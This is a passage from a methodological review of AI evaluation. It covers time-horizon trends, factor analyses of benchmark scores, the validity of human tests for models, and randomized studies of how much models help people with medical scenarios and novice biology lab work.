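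METR's November update moves closer to such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker when a task called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon based on coding tasks would not have shown this weakness in judgement.

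### Estimating human time from model results

Timing people on tasks that last days is slow and expensive, so *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates human completion times from models' results. It uses item response theory to infer each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it. That difficulty has no natural unit, so *BRIDGE* converts it to time by fitting a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of METR's human times. The line accounts for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute one should take a person nearly two hours.

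Liu and colleagues then predicted times for tasks outside METR's suite. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose with the rough time categories that engineers had assigned. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the time the first person or team took to solve the challenge. They included only challenges that at least one model had solved, so the predictions may not be as accurate for tasks that no model can solve, where estimates would be most useful.

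Liu and colleagues also estimate that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, compared with about seven in the original METR paper. This result is only partly independent of METR's work, although they call it independent validation. They used METR's human times to set their scale, included METR's tasks in their analysis, and started from METR's exponential trend when arguing for a straight line. The 81% fit doesn't rule out the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, because a line covering tasks from one second to 30 hours can fit well overall and still be wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are better evidence, since Liu and colleagues didn't use human times from either benchmark to set the scale.

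### When two measures speed up together

Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, both appear to have grown faster since 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* proposes that both accelerations may come from a change in the tests, so one may not confirm the other.

METR's suite combines very short tasks, most of them single steps, with longer tasks that take many steps. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task requiring 20 such steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%, assuming it can't recover from a mistake. Steady progress can therefore look like acceleration when models have mastered the short tasks and start to improve mainly on the long ones. According to the essay, METR's scores began to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly where the short tasks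 end.

Something similar may have happened to Epoch's index. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning began appearing in 2024, and the essay calculates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. They also test what the reasoning models of that period were good at. If these benchmarks did affect the index in this way, the two measures would agree because their makers changed the tests in similar ways at about the same time.

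A real acceleration would produce the same pattern, since reasoning models also arrived in 2024, and the essay concedes that its evidence is far from conclusive. Epoch's statistical method is meant to allow for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models, and may have done so correctly. Epoch also found the acceleration in a subset of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. The essay treats both results as support for its explanation, because most of the mathematics benchmarks are also new and separate models sharply. A stronger test would give models from before and after 2024 the same tasks, chosen to separate weak and strong models about equally well. If the acceleration disappeared, the change of tests would be the better explanation.

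The essay also objects to treating hours as units of capability. METR's horizon doubles with about every six percentage points added to the share of tasks solved. Nguyen and Fithian's results support a similar reading. When they estimated each model's ability without assuming a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, the abilities, once rescaled, almost matched METR's estimates. People also take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them, so an exponential rise in hours could reflect steady progress in ability. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes after METR's later corrections) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. That seems absurd as a claim about ability, but the increase is a reasonable estimate of how much longer the tasks in METR's suite could be before Opus 4.6 failed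 half the time.

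## Whether different benchmarks measure different capabilities

METR's time horizon gives each model one number, but developers usually report separate scores for reasoning, knowledge, coding and safety. If the benchmarks behind those scores measure different capabilities, some models should rank high on one kind and low on another. A reasoning score may provide little information about reasoning in particular if the same models rank highest on all the benchmarks.

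### Two constructs in two formats

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design to check whether different tests of people measure different traits. It produces a matrix of the correlations between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

Suppose an evaluator tests many models on reasoning and knowledge, using a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test for each. Another language model grades the written answers. The four tests form six pairs, two of each kind in the table. The correlations are invented.

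| Pair of tests | If scores reflect the construct | If scores reflect the format | If scores reflect one general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different format | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Different construct, same format | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Different construct, different format | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Real scores usually mix these influences. Suppose the construct accounts for 50% of the variation in each test's scores, the format for 30% and chance for the rest. Two tests of the same construct in different formats would then correlate 0.5. If reasoning and knowledge correlate 0.4, two tests of different constructs in the same format would correlate 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3, which is also 0.5. An evaluator who saw only these two figures might conclude that the tests don't distinguish reasoning from knowledge. But tests that differ in both construct and format would correlate only 0.2, so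 the shared format must have hidden the difference between the constructs.

### Reasoning and knowledge in 53 models

Nobody designed the existing AI benchmarks together, so they don't form such a neat grid. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to these benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks that claimed to measure similar things. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median one, and four on which formatting problems had probably distorted the rankings. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how well their rankings of the models agreed.

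Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed well, but reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. Summarisation was the only capability label that was distinct from the others. Among safety benchmarks, many correlations within the bias, refusal and safety detection groups were close to zero or negative, so two benchmarks with the same label could rank the models in unrelated ways. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the benchmarks were badly constructed, since a broad concept such as bias may have parts that need not correlate.

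They also examined individual answers, using the simplest item response model:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with two, one for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted them. AUC is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict the hidden answers clearly better.

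| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helped less when one was labeled reasoning and the other knowledge than when both were labeled reasoning, so the scores don't divide along those labels.

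Scores for over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless requests, did separate from scores for refusing harmful ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Both may still reflect one trait, because a cautious model refuses both kinds of request, which raises its refusal score and lowers its over-refusal score. The single-ability formula can't represent such an inverse relationship unless the evaluator first reverses one set of scores, as Desai and colleagues did for two other safety concepts. Over-refusal is more clearly separate from capability. Model rankings on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, were much closer to those on other over-refusal benchmarks than to those on benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

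Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not first remove the influence of general ability, which could hide real differences between benchmarks. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks and one knowledge benchmark each correlate 0.9 with general ability. That alone would make any two of them correlate 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the reasoning benchmarks correlate 0.86 with each other and 0.80 with the knowledge benchmark, the gap looks trivial. With general ability removed, the correlation between the reasoning benchmarks becomes (0.86 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.26, and their correlation with the knowledge benchmark becomes −0.05. The raw rankings in the study therefore don't distinguish reasoning from knowledge, but the two could still be partly separate skills.

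### Agreement that comes from the format

Some bias benchmarks report separate results for race and gender. If gender bias is a single property, two benchmarks' rankings of models for gender bias should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for gender and racial bias. Desai and colleagues instead found that results from the same benchmark agreed more closely, even when they concerned different groups of people.

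They then tried to predict how well each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree, based on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

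The coefficients are hard to interpret because format and concept overlap in this set. If most of the benchmarks that use a language model as judge are about refusal, the analysis may attribute agreement to the format when it comes from the concept. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark helps to separate the two, though it is only a single case. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the judged refusal benchmarks.

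Giving models the same items in two formats is a cleaner test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, did this with 200 text puzzles in which a model works out the missing cell of a three-by-three pattern. GPT-5 got 54.0% right when it chose from eight options and 60.5% when it wrote the answer itself. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56.0% to 38.5%. The two models were therefore within 2 points of each other on multiple choice but 22 points apart on written answers.

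### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a set of questions about social situations, and developers often report accuracy on it as their only measure of bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

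*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) had already grouped the bias benchmark BBQ with reasoning tasks. Desai and colleagues tested this grouping on their own data. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks, by 0.14. In this test, a model predicts a person's income from details such as race and education, and scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore score worse.

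These comparisons are a fairly easy test to pass, because the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any capability benchmark might be a closer match. Bias may still affect BBQ accuracy. But the correlations suggest that better reasoning is a likely cause of a rise in BBQ accuracy, so a developer would have to rule it out before citing the rise as evidence of less bias.

### Factors behind the scores

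Comparing benchmarks in pairs gives a long list of correlations. Factor analysis tries to explain them all with a few unobserved variables, called latent factors. The basic equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of scores and f is its position on each factor. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark, including error. With standardised scores and a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.8, their scores should have a correlation of 0.72. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for the mathematics scores and 64% for the coding scores.

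Item response theory applies the same idea to single answers. A three-parameter version also allows for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is again ability, a is discrimination, b is difficulty (now on the same scale as ability), and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with five options, c is 0.2, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of being right. Neither equation determines what a factor represents, so researchers name the factors afterwards by looking at which tests load on them.

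Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to 29 language models and 27 tasks, and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variation. The factor model fit the data poorly, which they expected with so few language models. Three of the four tasks that loaded most strongly on the language-modelling factor score a model by how well it predicts running text, while most of the other tasks require it to do something with the text. Models trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) tended to score lower on this factor and higher on reasoning. This difference could reflect two separate abilities or only the difference in test format.

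A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a similar factor in a much larger collection, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found one in a much smaller collection. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that a single factor was enough for 156 models on ten common benchmarks.

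| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns, 2025 | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models have become more uniform. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variation the tests have in common, whereas Krakauer's 90% is a share of all variation. Burnell and colleagues also divided the common variation among three correlated factors, which leaves less for the largest. The share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests has a correlation of r, the largest principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation) explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the total. When r is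 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 52% for 27.

### Five explanations of a dominant factor

In human psychology, Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests tend to correlate, and he proposed a general intelligence, g, as the cause. His critics accepted the correlations but disputed his explanation. Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on a sample from a large pool of small, independent skills, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If each test uses a random half of the skills, the scores on two tests should correlate at about 0.5 even without any general ability.

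Language models add possibilities that Spearman didn't have to consider.

| Explanation | Why scores would rise together | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | The same ability helps on every test | Improve it through one kind of task and see whether unrelated scores rise |
| Model size | Larger models do better at nearly everything | Compare models of the same size |
| Training data | Models with more or better web text have seen more of every subject, and perhaps more test items | Train models of the same size on different data |
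| Format | Every test rewards the same way of answering | Give the same items in several formats |
| Choice of models | The sample mixes very weak and very strong models | Compare models of similar age and overall level |

A larger model may do better on every test because its size has made it more able, so size and general ability are not clearly rival explanations. If so, removing the effect of size would also remove part of the ability. The training data could also give a model either real knowledge or recall of leaked test items.

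The choice of models can by itself produce a high correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 30% on each benchmark, and the other half are new and average 80%. Within each half, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, the correlation is still 0.86.

Krakauer tested a version of this by removing the trend in scores over time, and the largest component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but models that scored well for their date on one benchmark usually still did so on the others. Krakauer also reports that, on four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released in the year to March 2024 and 64% for those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason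 at length began to appear. The drop might mean that models have begun to specialise, but the later group contains four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. The later models also score nearer the top of the scale on some of these benchmarks, which leaves less room for consistent differences between them.

Krakauer's evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the largest component, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this follows arithmetically from removing the component. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark must be below it on others. That alone gives an average correlation of about −1/4. The correlations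 that stayed positive are more informative, including those between competition mathematics and advanced science questions, and between grade-school mathematics and writing short programs.

None of these analyses varied the training data while holding size constant, so they can't rule out that explanation. Format is also hard to rule out as an explanation when nearly all the tests use the same format, as in Kearns's collection.

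### Separating size from capability

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open models. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most strongly on it. This factor tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network.

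Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds a step before the usual equation. If n is the number of parameters:

capabilities = w × log n + remainder

transformed scores = L × capabilities + error

Size influences each capability by an amount w, and the capabilities influence the scores. Each capability can be higher or lower than the model's size predicts, and each task has its own error. The transformation accounts for scores flattening out near the level of guessing and near 100%. For a task with two options, it is the logarithm of (score − 0.5)/(1 − score), apart from constants. An increase from 95% to 99% then counts about three-quarters as much as an increase from 75% to 95%.

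| Analysis | Includes size | Transforms scores | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformation only | No | Yes | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the single dominant factor is an illusion. But the middle row has almost the same split without any information about size, so the transformation must have broken up the factor. The split also doesn't disprove a general ability, because the factors in these analyses can correlate with one another, and a general ability could explain those correlations. All three large factors in the structured model also rise with size.

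A simpler calculation in the thesis gives better evidence about size. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but among models of similar size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on others. Some of the remaining correlation may also come from scale, because parameter counts leave out how much data a model was trained on.

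Kearns also checked whether the estimated capabilities could predict new scores. Kearns left each of the 19 tasks out of the estimation in turn, used the weakest 80% of results on that task to learn how it related to the capabilities, and then predicted the strongest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

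The structured model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about 18% of the time, and Kearns reports that the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one task, on temporal sequences. Both methods clearly predicted better than size alone, so the scores contain information about capability that size does not. But Kearns did not run the prediction test without the size term, so it is unclear whether that term helps. It is also unclear whether the capabilities would carry over to a different kind of test, because the left-out tasks belong to the same multiple-choice benchmark as the others.

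### A general factor alongside specific ones

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 entries from the same leaderboard but examined answers to individual items in all six of its benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including a separate factor for each benchmark, a single factor for everything, and a bifactor model that has both. In the bifactor model, the probability of a correct answer is:

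P(correct) = σ(a₀g + a₁s − b)

The general factor g affects every item, s affects only the items in one benchmark, and a₀ and a₁ are the item's sensitivities to g and s. In predicting hidden answers, the single-factor model had an AUC of 0.90 and the bifactor model had 0.95. A model with fully separate factors also reached 0.95, but it fit the correlations between items less well because it allows no connection between benchmarks.

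Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes with model size, allowing for differences in training and in who submitted the model. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The other five specific factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. So when larger models score higher on a reasoning benchmark such as GPQA, nearly all of the improvement comes through the general factor.

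The clearest sign of a distinct capability came from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about its output. The factor specific to IFEval hardly changed with model size but was 1.82 units higher in models set up with a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions. The same models were lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which uses long reasoning stories, but that result was much less stable. Size and instruction training thus seem to affect different parts of the scores, which is better evidence of separate capabilities than a correlation between benchmarks. The evidence is still observational, and developers who trained their models to follow instructions may have differed in other ways.

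The analysis doesn't show that each specific factor matches its benchmark's label. As a control, Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures, and some of the more flexible ones still fitted well. They also found pairs of items whose answers were more strongly correlated than any of the six structures could explain. Many of the leaderboard's 4,000 entries are modified copies or blends of a few base models, so they amount to far fewer independent cases.

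Kearns's results are compatible with those of Hardy and colleagues, although the two appear to disagree about whether a general factor exists. Both find that scores have a great deal in common, and that much of what they have in common rises with model size. Kearns describes this shared part as several correlated factors, while Hardy and colleagues describe it as one general factor with smaller ones beside it. The correlations alone may not favour either description, as with the two theories of four benchmark items in the Stanford chapter.

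Ranking models by the general factor instead of the average score can change which models rank highest. When Hardy and colleagues did this, the overall order stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

### One number from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single factor from the start. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

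score = σ(α(C − D))

This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit a large set of published scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an index of 150 should score 73% on it, and a model with an index of 130 should score 27%. We can also use the index to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' scores link their benchmarks. This is useful when old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones.

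If the predicted scores are close to the real ones, one number summarizes each model's performance on these benchmarks well. But a good fit doesn't show what that number, C, stands for, because the formula has no term for size, training data or format. C would rise in the same way whether the right explanation was general ability or one of the other four.

A good overall fit can also hide specialisation. Suppose two models have the same index, which predicts that both will score 70% in mathematics and 70% in coding. The first scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in coding, and the second scores the reverse. Each model's errors cancel out, so the index doesn't show the difference, but a programmer would want the second model. Evaluators can look for specialisation by checking for patterns in the errors, such as whether models that beat their prediction on one coding benchmark also beat it on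 others. If they do, coding should have a separate score. Hardy and colleagues' result for IFEval suggests that following instructions may need one too.

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If Epoch AI added ten more mathematics benchmarks, models that are unusually good at mathematics would score higher on it, and the "general" capability it measures would become more mathematical. The same is true of any general factor, including the one Hardy and colleagues estimate.

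### Human tests in language models

Psychologists have detailed theories of how human abilities fit together. Applying them to AI models requires a test to depend on the same abilities, to the same degree, in people and in models. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. In the factor equation, it means that the loadings L have to match in the two groups. If they don't, a person and a model with equal scores may not have equal amounts of the same ability.

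Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben proposes as a guide for AI benchmarks, to leaderboard scores. According to Kearns, they assigned the leaderboard's tests to abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge but could not get an acceptable fit. They had to combine reading and writing with specialist knowledge in one factor, alongside the general factor. This is evidence against applying the human structure directly to AI, though the tests were ordinary AI benchmarks that were not designed to separate those abilities.

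The general factor also tends to be larger in models. Krakauer reports that the largest component explains 40–60% of the variation in human test scores, compared with 90% in his own analysis of models. But a wider range of ability makes this component larger, and a 2023 chatbot and a 2025 reasoning model differ much more than people who take the same test battery do.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models on tests that psychologists designed for people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their past moves. The models always had the full history, yet several scored near zero on the hardest version with images. Adding text to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information.

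For people, the test mainly measures memory, but Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information they already have. However, the models scored much higher when the test was given as text, which suggests that some of them had trouble reading the image. The weaker models often named boxes that didn't exist, which fits that explanation, while the stronger ones more often lost track of which boxes they had ruled out. Under either explanation, a low score means something different for a model than for a person.

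The researchers also checked whether the test versions that were harder for people were harder for models. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the order of difficulty agreed with the human order about as well as one person's agreed with another's (correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, against a human median of 0.79). The other eight models' orders either did not agree with the human order or partly reversed it. A theory developed for humans may therefore fit some models better than others, which would complicate any analysis that treats language models as one population.

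One result resembles the human pattern. Scores on the image version of the missing-cell puzzles, a standard test of fluid intelligence in people, correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC puzzles. They correlated only 0.09 with the average of 11 common benchmarks. We would expect this if both puzzle tests measured an ability to find abstract rules and ordinary benchmarks mostly missed that ability. But the 0.87 comes from six models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.99. Both tests also use grids of shapes, so skill at reading such grids could produce the same agreement. Comparing scores on the text version of the puzzles with ARC-AGI-2 scores, across many more models, would help to separate the two explanations.

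## Expert examinations and what people achieve with a model's help

Developers also give language models professional examinations written for people. People can use a high score to argue for two claims about different constructs. The narrower claim is that the model can answer questions like those in the examination. The broader claim is that people who use the model will do better at related tasks, such as choosing the right care as a patient or succeeding in a laboratory as a beginner.

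Evaluators call that improvement uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A model's uplift depends on who uses it, what else they can consult and what counts as success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that organisations also define the word in conflicting ways. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used the word for help with real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next.

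A model's knowledge helps someone only if three steps succeed. The person has to ask well, which includes mentioning the facts that matter. The model has to answer well. The person then has to understand the answer and be able to act on it. Suppose these steps succeed 80%, 90% and 60% of the time, and the person fails if any step fails. People with the model then succeed 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 43%, of the time. If 45% would have succeeded without it, the uplift is −2 percentage points, even though the model answers 90% of well-posed questions correctly. An examination tests only the model's answers to well-posed questions from an expert.

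### Members of the public with medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a model's performance is lost when people use it for medical help. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms at home. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, had to choose the right level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

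When given the full scenario on their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often as the people using models, so uplift was about zero for that task. Uplift was negative for naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the people using models, so its success rate must have been a little under half.

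| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In a conversation between a person and the model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second averages 26 points, and incomplete questions explain at least some of it. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out information that the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

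The further drop to the third row shows that people often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People's final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The scoring may have widened the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that lists many conditions has an advantage over a person who names one or two. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, because models and people both choose one of five options. On that measure the gap was only about 13 points, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

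Bean and colleagues also checked whether MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations, could have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models nearly always scored higher on these questions than people using the models did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. The two sets of results were also largely uncorrelated, though this is less certain than the gap in scores because one scenario had only six matching questions and another had ten.

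In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people chose the right care only 2 to 3 points more often. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition did not predict how often real people did.

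Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. A newer model might ask the patient for missing details, which would address one of the main failures. The participants were also not ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone worried about a real symptom. The size of the effect today is therefore uncertain. Even so, the licensing questions were a poor predictor of how well people would do with these models' help, because the same models scored well on them at the time.

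### A virology examination

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Such results worried biosecurity researchers because a model that gives expert advice might help a beginner do dangerous work.

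*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Experts averaged 22.2%, which is better than it sounds, because someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time will get all six right only 22.5% of the time. The scoring also magnifies differences, since raising that 78% to 81% would raise the score to about 28%.

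The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes tests of its own model, describes the examination as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The developer also left out the questions that need images, which make up 172 of the 279 in the full set. The result therefore does not cover diagnosing a problem from what is visible, which a beginner in a laboratory would often need help with.

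Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who lack this knowledge can get it from models. For the written tests, ten people without a scientific background answered some questions with several leading models of 2025 and others with the internet only. On the virology test they scored 27.7% with models, slightly better than the experts, and 5.1% without. Over eight sets of biology tasks, including coding tasks for a separate group of 47, the paper reports that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

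This large uplift was in answering examination questions, where a person can pass on a model's answer without understanding it. Models alone often did better than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while people with models scored 25.3%. People with models did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation helps on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found the questions online, which is another possible explanation for the higher score.

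One task shows that measured uplift depends on what the control group is given. Everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key information, and people with models did no better than people without (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues think the paper had already supplied what a model would otherwise have helped people find. They also report that they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and that models sometimes refused to help. Either could have affected the result.

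### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the last step, from understanding an answer to acting on it. Laboratory results provide a criterion outside the examination, much as maintainers' decisions do for software patches. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models included o3, which had done so well on the virology test, and had no safety classifiers to block their answers.

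The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a gap just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but it is one of several comparisons, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims.

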